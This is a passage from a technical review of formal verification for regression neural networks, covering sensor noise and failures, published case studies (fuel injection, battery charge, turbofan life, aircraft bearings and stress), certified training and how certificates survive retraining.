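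The substitute also becomes less accurate over time. If the true value can move by 0.05 per step, a reading held for six steps may be wrong by a further 0.3, and its interval must widen to cover that error. The check can also make the system less stable under noise. A healthy reading of 0.6 with an error of 0.2 may fall to 0.4, and the software then replaces it with a different number. A verifier can handle this rule by treating "accepted" and "rejected" as separate cases, each with its own simple formula for h. If the network also receives a flag that marks substituted readings, the verifier must set the flag to the right value in each case.

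Detecting a failure may also take several time steps. Software that marks a sensor as stuck after five identical readings has already passed some of them to the network. Unless the software later corrects these readings, they stay in the sensor window until newer ones replace them, so the input set needs a pattern for this period.

Voting can remove the need for failure pieces. If three sensors measure the same quantity v, each within e of it when working, the model can be given the median of their readings. When one sensor fails, the other two readings still lie in [v − e, v + e]. The median of three numbers lies between any two of them, so it stays in that interval whatever the failed sensor reports. A noise proof for this interval therefore also covers the failure of any one sensor. An average does not give this protection, because one reading of 0 lowers it by about a third. With only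 two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot identify the faulty sensor.

The median of three readings can be computed using only maxima and minima. Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), a verifier can add the median to the network as extra layers. Interval bounds on the median are exact if the three readings vary independently. The median never decreases when a reading rises, so its lower and upper bounds are the medians of the readings' lower and upper bounds, respectively.

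Two simultaneous failures can make the vote fail. EASA's NADIR project has defined tests for aircraft monitors that should detect simultaneous faults in the sensors for angle of attack, total pressure, static pressure and altitude. A certificate that relies on such a monitor has to cover the faults the monitor may miss.

### Measured effects and missing proofs

Most evidence about sensor failures in regression networks comes from switching sensors off and measuring the resulting errors. In *Neural net modeling of equilibria in NSTX-U*, Wai, Boyer and Kolemen (2022) did this for a network that estimates the position and shape of the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. The network's inputs include 75 magnetic probes, 55 flux loops and 35 signals for currents in the vessel wall. They set each magnetic probe's reading to zero in turn and averaged the errors over all 75 probes.

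| Estimated quantity | Median error, all probes | Median error, one dead probe | 90th percentile, all probes | 90th percentile, one dead probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer radius of the plasma | 3.5 mm | 8.3 mm | 12.1 mm | 27.0 mm |
| Height of the current's centre | 2.4 mm | 8.3 mm | 6.7 mm | 17.9 mm |
| Upper gap to the wall | 2.5 mm | 10.4 mm | 7.8 mm | 21.2 mm |
| Lower gap to the wall | 3.5 mm | 12.8 mm | 10.0 mm | 29.8 mm |

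Wai and colleagues say the errors roughly doubled. That fits many of the 90th percentiles, but the median errors for the seven reported quantities grew by factors of 1.8 to 4.2. They judge the result workable, but with reduced capability because operators would probably have to keep the plasma further from the wall. The network had already been trained with some probes randomly zeroed.

Averaging over the probes hides the most harmful one, the one a stability requirement depends on. Sensors can differ widely in how much their loss matters. *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation* (2024) found that, on two of its data sets, some models lost more robustness when the optical sensor was missing than when other sensors were. The plasma test also tried only one faulty value, zero, and measured the error against a reference calculation rather than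 the change in the network's output.

Enumeration would fit this network well. A single dead probe gives 75 pieces per test case, and two dead probes give another 2,775. The software compresses the probe readings into a smaller set of weighted sums before the network receives them. A verifier would have to include this step as an extra layer, because one dead probe shifts many of the sums together, and separate intervals would treat those shifts as independent.

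Searches found no published study that certifies the output of the plasma network, or any other regression network, under sensor failures. Those covering 2025 and 2026 found ℓ0 verifiers, but these were tested on image classifiers. Deng and colleagues cite a fairly similar verifier, by Bunel and colleagues, for networks that reconstruct a signal from a small number of measurements. Pal and colleagues remarked in 2023 that little work had verified regression networks on time series. Their single-sensor, single-step perturbation matches the pattern of an intermittent fault, but it keeps the reading within a small percentage of its true value. The perturbations in the Collins benchmark are larger, but still far too small to bring a reading to zero.

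## What have the case studies found?

The main published case studies of regression networks concern sensor noise rather than sensor failures. Bosch, Collins Aerospace and Airbus each took part in one, and researchers at Vanderbilt University carried out another on public data. Some networks proved stable on every window of sensor data the researchers checked, but one missed its requirement on most windows even without added noise.

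### Fuel injection

Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, trained a virtual sensor, a model that estimates a quantity from the readings of other sensors. Their network estimates how much fuel an engine has injected during an interval. Its inputs are a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another, whose value hardly changes over the interval. The network has only one hidden layer, with 32 ReLUs, because it has to fit into an engine controller. Wong and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000.

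They allowed an error of 1% in every reading of the first sensor and 0.1% in the reading of the second, based on the noise they saw in the measurements. For each test example, they looked for the largest error the network could make anywhere in the box and divided it by the true fuel quantity. They then averaged the results over all examples instead of setting a tolerance that each example had to meet. If l and u are certified bounds on the output and r is the true value, the error is at most the larger of |l − r| and |u − r|.

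| Mean relative error | Standard training | Training with random noise | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 6.61% | 6.79% | 10.78% |
| Random noise, 1,000 draws | 8.76% | 7.86% | 10.89% |
| Worst noise found by PGD | 43.88% | 33.38% | 16.40% |
| Exact worst case (mixed-integer program) | 45.63% | 35.07% | 16.51% |
| Faster, looser certified bound | 50.09% | 40.29% | 16.84% |

Random noise raises the standard network's error by about 2 percentage points, while worst-case noise raises it by 39. An engineer who tested this network only with random noise would conclude that noise hardly matters. Wong and colleagues accept that the worst case may never occur in a real fuel sensor. They use the certified error, which holds for every noise pattern in the box, as a specification.

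Robust training minimises a certified bound on the error instead of the error at the recorded readings. It cut the worst-case error from 45.63% to 16.51%, but raised the error without noise from 6.61% to 10.78%. For the largest fifth of fuel quantities, the noise-free error rose from 2.5% to 6.8%, and the worst-case error fell from 15.1% to 9.1%. For the smallest fifth, the noise-free error rose from 16.0% to 19.8%, and the worst-case error fell from 125.4% to 34.5%. Relative errors are large for small quantities partly because the error is divided by the true quantity.

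Accuracy matters more for large fuel quantities, so Wong and colleagues also trained a network to be robust only in the top 40% of the range. In that range, its error without noise was 3%, close to the standard network's 2.7%. Under any noise in the box, its error was at most 10.69% on average, compared with 17.78% for the standard network. It remained very sensitive to noise elsewhere, with a worst-case error of 107% for the smallest fifth of quantities.

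The triangle inequality turns these errors into bounds on stability. On average, the largest change that noise can cause in the output is at least the worst-case error minus the noise-free error, and at most their sum. For the standard network, the PGD results alone imply an average of at least 43.88 − 6.61 = 37.3% of the true value. For the robust network, the average is at most 16.51 + 10.78 = 27.3%. The robust network is therefore more stable on average, although it is less accurate without noise.

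The 16.51% is a mean over 1,000 test examples, each under the noise that affects it most. The error of a single estimate can be higher, and the mean for small fuel quantities is twice as high. A maintenance or safety requirement that applies to every estimate would have to be checked against the largest of the 1,000 values.

A mixed-integer program found the exact worst cases for all the test examples in 15 to 20 minutes per network, or about a second per example. The faster bound was 4.5 points too high for the standard network but only 0.3 points too high for the robust one.

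### Battery charge and turbofan life

Pal and colleagues checked their battery and turbofan networks with star sets that over-approximate each undecided ReLU. The networks accept windows of any length, and the analysis can follow them, but the published tests use 30 time steps. For each network, Pal and colleagues took 100 consecutive windows from one recording and computed a range for the output at each. They summarised the results with two percentages:

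- *Percentage sample robustness* (PR) is the share of windows whose computed range lies entirely inside the permitted band.
- *Percentage overlap robustness* (POR) is the average share of the computed range that lies inside the band.

If the true RUL is 50 cycles and the permitted band runs from 40 to 60, a computed range of 45 to 65 has 15 of its 20 cycles inside the band. This window adds nothing to PR but counts as 75% towards POR.

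The battery network was trained on a driving cycle at 25 °C and tested on data from −10 °C. The permitted output range was ±5% around the actual charge, and the noise was a percentage of the mean.

| Noise | One signal: PR | One signal: POR | All five signals: PR | All five signals: POR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 73.87% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 35.95% |

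With noise on one signal, both scores were still 100% at a noise level of 10%. With noise on all five, PR fell from 100% to zero between 1% and 2.5%. The POR values may explain this sudden drop. When the computed range covers the whole band, POR is the width of the band divided by the width of the range. POR halved when the noise doubled from 2.5% to 5%, so the range roughly doubled, as it would for a nearly linear network. On that basis, the range would just fill the band at a noise level of about 1.8%. If that level is similar for every window, PR would fall from 100% to zero close to it.

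Pal and colleagues computed only over-approximate ranges and did not search for counterexamples, so the zero at 2.5% noise does not show that the battery network is unstable. The study dates from 2023, and the current version of their tool, NNV, might be able to determine whether the network is stable on these windows.

The scores were the same to two decimal places whether the noise affected only the last time step or all 30. Pal and colleagues suggest that the last time step has the greatest effect on this network's output. Applying the noise to all 30 steps increased the running time for one signal from 0.7 to 21 seconds per window. The paper's text describes this as almost three times longer, but the times it reports differ by a factor of 30. With noise in all five signals and all 30 steps, the time grew from 36 seconds at 1% noise to 92 seconds at 5%.

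The turbofan network did much worse. Its permitted band was ±10 cycles around the true RUL, and the windows came from a single engine.

| Noise | One reading: PR / POR | One channel, 30 steps: PR / POR | All 17 channels, one step: PR / POR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% / 13% | 13% / 13.31% | 13% / 13% |
| 2.5% | 13% / 13% | 12% / 13.13% | 13% / 13% |
| 5% | 13% / 13% | 8% / 12.64% | 13% / 13% |

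The noise levels in this table are those listed with the results, but the paper's text gives them as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%.

With one noisy reading, PR and POR are both 13%. The 13 windows that pass account for the whole POR score, so the computed ranges of the other 87 do not overlap the permitted band. Because the computed range always contains the network's noise-free output, that output was more than 10 cycles off at those 87 windows. Pal and colleagues also remark that the network does not follow the actual RUL well.

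Noise explains only a small part of the failures. Of the 13 windows where the network was accurate enough, 8 still passed with the highest noise on one channel at all 30 steps. The results for the other 5 are unknown because the over-approximate output ranges crossed the edge of the band. A test with the band around f(x), the network's output without noise, would have measured the network's stability at all 100 windows, including those where it is inaccurate.

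The turbofan results also show that POR can misleadingly rise when more readings are noisy. With 1% noise, it rose from 13% to 13.31% when the noise spread from one reading to 30. More noise widens the computed range, so at some windows where the estimate was wrong, the range began to overlap the permitted band, which raised the score. POR is also not a probability, because real outputs may not be spread evenly over the computed range, and part of that range may contain none.

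Pal and colleagues also examined monotonicity for this engine by fitting a straight line to the computed RUL bounds over time. They take the line's downward slope as a guarantee that the estimate decreases, but the slope shows only the overall trend, and individual estimates can still rise from one step to the next.

At the highest noise level, verifying one channel over 30 steps took 108 seconds per window on a laptop, or about three hours for all 100 windows. Pal and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only recorded data and did not consider live data streams or limited memory. They see a need to link such scores more closely to practical industrial problems.

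### Bearings at Collins Aerospace

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* describes a two-step method for verifying the bearing estimator. The first step uses abstract interpretation to try to prove each property at the points in the test data. The second uses simulation to search for counterexamples to any properties left unproved.

The requirements include stability and monotonicity, which the engineers wrote as linear constraints and passed to an existing verification tool. They report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. They used properties at test points to approximate a requirement on all inputs, and they leave gathering experimental evidence for this approximation and calculating how large its error can be to future work. EASA and Collins Aerospace also demonstrated formal methods on a remaining-life estimator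 in their joint 2023 ForMuLA report.

The public benchmark that Kirov and Rollini built from this estimator has three convolutional networks, which differ in the number of filters and the size of the sensor window. According to Ladner and colleagues, they have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. All three were trained on the same time series, which record how a mechanical component degrades during flight. A script picks random windows from the test data and generates stability and monotonicity properties around them, while the "if-then" properties come with the benchmark.

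The stability properties allow 2 to 16 inputs, at most 4% of the window, to vary by 5% to 40%. Such large errors in so few inputs could represent a short disturbance on a few sensors, but not ordinary measurement noise.

VNN-COMP 2026 used 41 specifications from this benchmark, which gave 62 problems across the three networks. The time limits totaled six hours, or just under six minutes per problem on average. Eleven of the 13 tools entered, and several solved all 62 problems. Current tools are fast enough for networks of this size and properties of this kind, but the 2022 benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best ones. Letting every reading in the window vary would make the problems harder and more representative of ordinary sensor noise.

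Tools get credit for refuting a property as well as for proving it, so a perfect score also does not mean that the bearing networks are stable. For example, the two best tools on the competition's cGAN benchmark of generated road images solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 properties and refuting 12.

### Aircraft stress at Airbus

Of the four studies, only the Airbus study got a definite result for every test point with all inputs varying at once. Ducoffe and colleagues trained five surrogate models for between 2 and 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Each model has two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs. All 216 input loads vary by 5%, and all 81 output stresses must stay within the "bow tie" tolerance.

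Their pipeline runs PGD first, then linear bounds, and finally a mixed-integer program with a limit of 300 seconds per point. Ducoffe and colleagues give full results for two of the models:

| Result for 1,000 test points | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by PGD | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by linear bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the mixed-integer program | 4 | 23 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |
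| Time for the whole pipeline | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the mixed-integer program alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

PGD found every violation. The mixed-integer program received only 4 and 23 points, all of which were stable. Simple attacks may not remain sufficient, however. Ducoffe and colleagues expect counterexamples to be harder to find in more stable networks, and the formal steps to take longer as a result.

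Linear bounds verified most of the stable points in about two seconds. They were less effective on the model with more training, and the 23 points they left unresolved took 307 of the pipeline's 320 seconds. A small loss of precision can therefore account for most of the total running time.

Ducoffe and colleagues mention that the steps could run in a different order. Based on their figures, proving first, as Collins Aerospace does, would probably have been slightly faster. Computing linear bounds for all 1,000 points of the 2-epoch model took 3.3 seconds and would have left 446 points for PGD. If attack time is proportional to the number of points, the whole pipeline would have taken about 12 seconds instead of 16.6. For the 500-epoch model, the order makes a negligible difference because the same 23 points remain for the slow last step either way.

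More training did not make the models more stable. The share of unstable points was 44.2% after 2 epochs and 44.8% after 500. Some of the 81 outputs were much easier to attack than others. Most violations occurred at stresses above 10 in absolute value, where the tolerance is 5% of the output. Violations almost never occurred below that level, where the tolerance is a fixed 1.

Part of the problem may lie in the requirement. A 5% error in the inputs keeps the worst-case output error at 5% only if all the contributions have the same sign. Suppose the true stress is a weighted sum of the loads, with some loads contributing +60 in total and the others −40. The stress is 20, so the 5% tolerance is 1. If every load is off by 5% in the least favourable direction, the positive part changes by 3 and the negative part by 2, so the stress changes by 5. Even a network that reproduced this formula perfectly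 would count as unstable. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude from their experiments that it is worth examining whether looser limits would be feasible.

In slides from November 2024, Ducoffe gives a "stability accuracy" of about 40% for the current models but does not define the term. The slides also list about 45% of the test data as unstable, which matches the published results and would leave 55% stable, so the 40% may refer to newer models or to a stricter measure. Both 40% and 55% are too low for a network that must meet a safety requirement at every point. The models in the published study were research prototypes, and Airbus was still improving the versions meant for use.

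### Why the percentages are not comparable

| Case | Readings that vary | Requirement | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel injection, robust network | all, by 0.1% or 1% | none; measures the mean worst-case error | 16.5% mean error | about 1 s per example |
| Battery, one signal | 1 or 30 of 150, by up to 10% | within 5% of the true charge | 100% proved | 0.7 to 21 s per window |
| Battery, all signals | 5 or 150 of 150, by 2.5% | within 5% of the true charge | 100% unknown | 0.8 to 59 s per window |
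| Turbofan, one channel | 30 of 510, at the highest noise level | within 10 cycles of the true RUL | 8% proved, 87% refuted, 5% unknown | 108 s per window |
| Collins benchmark | 2 to 16 of 400 to 800, by 5% to 40% | stability (also monotonicity and "if-then") | all 62 problems solved by several tools | limit of about 6 min per problem |
| Airbus, 500 epochs | all 216, by 5% | 81 outputs within the bow tie around f(x) | 55% proved, 45% refuted | 0.3 s per point |

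The table does not show whether the battery network is more stable than the Airbus network, because the two results cover different errors. The battery network's score of 100% proved is for noise on one signal, while the Airbus network's 55% is for an error in every load. The battery network's score falls to 0% when the noise covers all five signals and rises from 1% to 2.5%, so it depends heavily on the noise that the researchers chose.

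The number of outputs also matters, because an Airbus test point passes only if all 81 outputs do. If the outputs failed independently, each would need to pass at about 99.3% of the points for the network to reach 55.8% (0.993⁸¹ ≈ 0.56). The failures are actually concentrated in certain outputs, but a network with 81 outputs still has many more ways to fail than one with a single output.

The results also differ in how far they generalise beyond the test points. The 1,000 Airbus points follow the same distribution as the training data, so 55% is a reasonable estimate for similar loads. The battery and turbofan windows are consecutive, and neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 time steps. Each set of 100 windows therefore covers only about 130 steps of one recording, and another engine or another part of the battery test could give a very different score. The share of Collins problems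 that a tool solves measures the tool's performance and can't be used to estimate how often the network is stable in service.

The studies also differ in how they set the tolerance. Airbus centres it on the noise-free output f(x), Pal and colleagues centre it on the true value, and the fuel-injection study has no pass criterion. Such studies would be easier to compare if they reported the certified output range for each window in physical units, along with the noise-free output, because readers could then apply the same tolerance to all of them.

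## Can a network be trained so that its stability can be proved?

Robust training, usually called certified training, includes the bounds from abstract interpretation in the training loss. In the fuel-injection study, it cut the worst-case error under noise by almost two thirds but made the network less accurate on undisturbed readings. Other training methods also improve behaviour under noise or sensor failures, but most provide no proof of stability.

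### Why ordinary training is not enough

Ordinary regression training minimises the mean squared error at the recorded windows, so it does not constrain the outputs for nearby inputs. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity and always agree in the training data. The formulas 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ then fit the data equally well. If each reading may be off by up to 0.2, the first formula's output changes by at most 0.2 and the second's by up to 3.8, because the second's large weights cancel only while the sensors agree. The formula x₁ also fits the data and is as stable under noise as the average, but its output falls to zero if the first sensor fails and reads zero.

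A stable network may still be hard to verify if many of its neurons could be either on or off under noise. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) fed noisy copies of digit images to several networks and counted the ReLUs that switched on or off. Ordinarily trained networks had far more of these than networks trained for robustness. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports that interval bounds are reasonable for robustly trained networks but fail to certify ordinarily trained ones.

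A small network may not need special training to be verifiable. The Airbus pipeline either proved or disproved stability at every test point without such training. However, it found violations at about 45% of the points, and a better verifier cannot remove them.

### A training loss made from certified bounds

For each training window x with target t, certified training computes bounds l and u on the output over the box around x. The squared error (y − t)² is a parabola in y, so its largest value on [l, u] is at one of the two ends. Every window x′ in the box therefore satisfies

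(f(x′) − t)² ≤ max((u − t)², (l − t)²).

Wong and colleagues minimise the right-hand side, which they call the robust mean squared error. The bounds depend on the weights through sums, products and maxima, so standard training software can compute the gradient.

In the two-sensor network with t = 2, interval bounds of [1.2, 2.4] give a loss of max(0.4², 0.8²) = 0.64. Linear bounds of [1.4, 2.4] give 0.36, and the true worst-case loss is 0.16. The ordinary squared error at the nominal reading is zero.

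To see how this loss changes a network, put an adjustable weight c on the right-hand ReLU:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − c·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 1) the right-hand ReLU outputs zero, so y = 2 and the ordinary loss is zero for every c. For c ≥ 0, interval analysis gives the range [1.6 − 0.4c, 2.4] and a certified loss of (0.4 + 0.4c)². This loss falls from 0.64 at c = 1 to 0.16 at c = 0, so minimising it moves c towards zero. At c = 0 the network computes y = x₁ + x₂, for which interval analysis gives the exact range and proves stability for δ = 0.4.

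The true range at (1, 1) was already [1.6, 2.4] when c was 1, so here training makes the network easier to verify but no more stable. If the network needs the second ReLU for windows where the first sensor reads much higher than the second, removing it makes the network less accurate. Mao and colleagues note that interval training systematically deactivates neurons to make the bounds more precise.

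An engineer can adapt the loss to the errors that matter most. Giving (u − t)² more weight than (l − t)² penalises possible overestimates of RUL more heavily than underestimates. Wong and colleagues targeted large fuel quantities by giving a weight of 0.8 to the ordinary loss on all the data and 0.2 to the robust loss on those quantities. A RUL network could target windows near the end of life in the same way. Replacing t with f(x) would penalise only the change in output that noise causes. Training would still need the ordinary loss, because a network that always gave the same output would have zero penalty.

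### Increasing the noise gradually

An untrained deep network can have extremely wide interval bounds. If training uses the full noise radius from the start, the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to shrink the weights until the output hardly depends on the sensors. Training therefore usually starts with the ordinary loss and then increases the radius ε from zero. In the two-sensor network, the interval loss is (4ε)², which is 0 at ε = 0, 0.16 at ε = 0.1 and 0.64 at ε = 0.2.

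Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trace this procedure to Gowal and colleagues, who introduced training with interval bound propagation (IBP). Gowal's team increased the radius over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the certified loss. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by choosing initial weights that keep the bounds from exploding and adding a penalty that stabilises training.

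Newer methods use a training loss that is not a sound bound. SABR uses a gradient attack to find a harmful input and computes interval bounds only on a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss at the attacked input and the loss from interval bounds over the whole input set. Neither method can cause a false proof, because a sound verifier still has to check the trained network over the whole input set. That check is necessary after any certified training, since a low average loss on the training windows doesn't guarantee that a particular test window meets its tolerance.

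### Which other methods help with a proof?

| Training method | Effect on verification |
|---|---|
| Adding random noise to the readings | improves measured behaviour only |
| Adversarial training | improves measured behaviour and may make a proof easier |
| Certified training | makes a proof easier |
| Lipschitz limits on the weights | give a proof, if the limit is small enough for the tolerance |
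| Randomly removing sensors | improves measured behaviour only |

In the fuel-injection study, adding random noise helped much less than certified training. Adversarial training uses PGD to find a harmful input in each box and trains the network on it. Because PGD may miss the worst input, the resulting loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. A loss computed from certified bounds can overestimate the worst case but never underestimate it.

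Mao and colleagues compared adversarial training with certified training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with noise of 2/255 of the pixel range. After adversarial training, 72.4% of the test images withstood strong attacks, but the verifier could not prove stability for any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. With the best certified training method, 67.7% withstood attack and 64.4% were proved stable. They record the proved share after adversarial training as approximately zero, but ten failures are weak evidence for that figure, since they would still be fairly likely if the true share were 20%. The result also depends on the size of the network. The fuel-injection network was small enough to verify exactly whatever the training method.

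### Limiting the weights

A Lipschitz limit K guarantees that the output changes by at most K times the largest change in any reading. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) lists Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises high sensitivity during training, as one approach to certified training.

One way to compute K is to add the absolute weights in each row of a layer, take the largest sum, and multiply the largest sums of all layers. ReLUs never amplify a change, so they don't increase K. In the two-sensor network, the first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output layer has the row (1, −1). The absolute weights in each row add up to 2, so K = 2 × 2 = 4. With errors of up to 0.2, the output changes by at most 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, the same guarantee as with intervals.

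After each update, training can enforce a limit by scaling down any row whose sum exceeds it. A cap of 2 on the first layer and 1 on the output layer would guarantee stability for δ = 0.4, and y = x₁ + x₂ meets both caps. The guarantee holds around every input, but a network with a low K cannot respond sharply to a reading anywhere, even where the correct RUL changes quickly. The product also tends to overestimate the sensitivity of deep networks, because the worst rows of different layers may never act together.

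### Removing sensors during training

Setting randomly chosen sensors to zero during training discourages a network from relying on any one of them. Kurosawa's 2026 experiment used 28,462 windows, each with eight channels and 256 time steps, from seismometers, a fibre-optic cable in a borehole and vibrating machines. During training, each channel had a 20% chance of being set to zero, but at least one was always kept. The task was event detection, not regression. A score of 0.5 again means guessing.

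| Test condition | Trained without sensor removal | Trained with sensor removal |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors working, no added noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Four of eight sensors lost | 0.741 | 0.982 |
| Seven of eight sensors lost | 0.543 | 0.586 |
| Noise with about three times the signal's power | 0.603 | 0.899 |

These scores are for Kurosawa's own, fairly elaborate network. Losing seven sensors is an extreme test, and the random removal would drop that many in only about one training window in 12,000.

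The two simple convolutional detectors had the same training and scored 0.986 and 0.993 with four sensors lost, but they failed in strong noise. The benefit under noise therefore depends on the architecture as well as the training, as Kurosawa acknowledges. He compared training with and without sensor removal only on the elaborate network, so the experiment does not measure how much it helped the simple ones. The scores are also averages over random sets of lost sensors, so they do not establish performance on the worst set.

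Changing the network can make it much more stable under sensor failures if the sensors are redundant. Suppose both sensors in the running example measure the same quantity. The function y = 2·max(x₁, x₂) gives the same output as the original network whenever the sensors agree. With noise of 0.2 and at most one sensor reading zero, its output stays within [1.6, 2.4], so a tolerance of 0.4 is enough, compared with 2 for the original network. But a sensor stuck at a high value would make the output too high, so the training has to include the failures that matter.

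Sensor removal could also be used in certified training, because the robust loss can be computed from any sound bounds. These include the bounds from the k-failure rule, which cover every allowed combination of failed sensors. It is not yet known whether such training would work well on an RUL network.

### What does provability cost in accuracy?

The most detailed measurements come from image classifiers. The table combines the accuracy of ordinary training from Mao and colleagues with certified training results for the same architecture from Kaulen and colleagues. For each benchmark, it shows whichever of their listed results has the highest share of proved images. An image counts as proved only if the network classifies it correctly for every allowed noise pattern.

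| Images | Noise, as a share of the pixel range | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, certified training | Proved, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.3% | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 48.0% | 39.8% | 30.7% |

Training for provable stability reduces accuracy slightly on digits but severely on photographs at the higher noise level. Training settings can matter as much as the method. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, CROWN-IBP, which combines interval and linear bounds, reached 67.6% accuracy and 57.1% proved accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues raised these figures to 76.3% and 60.9% by searching over many settings at once. Keeping some weight on the ordinary loss was important to the improvement.

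At the high noise level of 8/255, plain interval training already proved about 35% in 2021, and newer methods have hardly improved on that. Researchers often use the test images to choose their settings. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images instead, the results were worse, so the figures in the table are somewhat too high.

These percentages may not apply to sensor networks. Widening a classifier's output range does no harm until another class could overtake the correct one, whereas the regression loss penalises any widening that moves the worse bound further from the target. Sensor networks also tend to have fewer inputs and learn simpler functions, which could make certified training easier. The fuel-injection study provides direct evidence for regression, but it covers only one data set and one very small network.

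### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

A tighter bound is closer to the real worst case, so it should be a better guide for training. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found the opposite when they trained the same digit classifier with different bounds and noise of 0.3:

| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Images proved after training |
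|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| CROWN-IBP, linear bounds for the output only | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly/CROWN) | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tightness score measures how much each method can prove about one ordinarily trained network over a range of noise levels. Jovanović and colleagues prove that, if optimisation were perfect, a bound that is always tighter could never give a worse result. The problem must therefore come from how gradient descent works with these bounds.

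Their first explanation is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. DeepPoly switches the lower line of an undecided ReLU from 0 to z when u becomes larger than −l. For the output ReLU(z) with z in [−0.4, 0.4], it uses the line 0, so the lower bound is 0. If a small change in a weight shifts the range to [−0.399, 0.401], it uses the line z, and the lower bound drops to −0.399. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this drop. Their second explanation is sensitivity, meaning that some losses curve so strongly as the weights change that the gradient predicts them poorly even over a short step. Interval bounds avoid both problems.

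Mao and colleagues add that training on interval bounds restricts the weights, because the bounds become precise only for certain kinds of network. At low noise, the networks with the most images proved stable had the loosest interval bounds, which suggests that a milder restriction works better. A more powerful verifier can then supply the precision that the intervals lack. The relationship was less clear at high noise.

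Wong and colleagues trained their fuel-injection network with bounds equivalent to those of DeepZ, and it became much easier to certify. They did not try interval bounds, so their study does not show which bounds are best for regression. It would be sensible to train a network with each and compare the two using the same verifier.

### What happens to a certificate after retraining?

A certificate applies only to the weights that the verifier checked. If retraining raises c from 1 to 1.5 in the two-sensor example, the output at (1, 1) is still 2, but the readings (1.2, 0.8) now give 1.4. The network is no longer stable for δ = 0.4 or δ = 0.5, and an accuracy test at the nominal reading would not reveal this.

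Pham and Sun developed certified continual learning to preserve verified properties when a network learns from new data. The "regression" in their title appears to mean a fault introduced by an update, as in software engineering, because all their experiments concern classification. Their certificate stores an interval for every neuron, and the method uses these intervals in several steps:

1. It samples a few inputs from each certified input set, labels them with the old network's answers and adds them to the new training data.
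2. It penalises changes that move neurons outside their stored intervals.
3. After training, it checks the stored intervals layer by layer and verifies a property again if its certificate has broken.
4. If that fails, it adjusts individual neurons, widening the stored intervals first where the property allows it.

In one test, networks learned half the classes in a data set, and DeepPoly verified their robustness around 25 images. The networks then learned the other half.

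| Retraining method | Digits: proofs kept | Digits: accuracy | CIFAR-10: proofs kept | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 of 25 | 46.9% | 0 of 25 | 37.0% |
| With samples from the certified sets | 25 | 75.3% | 25 | 29.6% |
| With 20% of the old data | 23 | 93.0% | 4 | 46.8% |
| Full method | 25 | 74.7% | 25 | 33.0% |
| Full method with 20% of the old data | 25 | 93.2% | 25 | 39.8% |

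Most of the benefit came from the added samples. In the main experiments, only one network, a collision-avoidance model, needed its neurons adjusted. On CIFAR-10, preserving the proofs lowered accuracy by 7 points when old data was available.

Preserved certificates are also weak evidence of how well the network handles other inputs. In another test, a digit classifier learned two digits at a time. The full method, without old data, kept all 25 proofs for images of 0 and 1 through four updates, but the final network recognised none of the test images of the digits 2 to 7.

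Applying the method to RUL would require changing the property. Suppose a certificate guarantees an output between 45 and 55 cycles for inputs near a window where the old estimate was 50. If new data show that the correct value is 40, preserving that certificate would prevent the network from predicting it. The new network should instead be stable around its own estimate, so the verifier has to recompute f(x) and the permitted range after each update. For a network as small as the Airbus models, repeating the whole verification takes only minutes and is probably simpler than preserving old proofs.

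## How far does a certificate reach beyond the inputs and noise that were checked?

A stability proof covers one input window and one set of sensor errors, and it bounds only the change in the output. In service, the network receives other windows, sometimes with larger errors, and the people who use the estimate mostly want to know whether it is accurate. Extending the proof to other windows, to noise that can fall outside that set, or to the accuracy of the estimate requires a separate argument for each.

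### Between the test points

If a model's input is a window of 160 readings, from eight sensors over 20 time steps, a box that spans a tenth of each reading's range covers 0.1¹⁶⁰, or 10⁻¹⁶⁰, of the input space. A thousand separate boxes of this size cover 10⁻¹⁵⁷. Proofs around test points apply only inside their boxes, so they leave out almost all of the input space by volume.

Volume understates a certificate's coverage, though, because real windows fill very little of the input space. Neighbouring readings from one sensor are nearly equal, and several sensors respond to the same load or temperature. Most of the volume is windows that no machine would produce, such as a temperature that jumps across the sensor's whole range at every step. If three slowly changing quantities determined the entire window, a box spanning 10% of each quantity's range would cover a thousandth of the possible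 states, and 1,000 well-placed boxes could cover them all.

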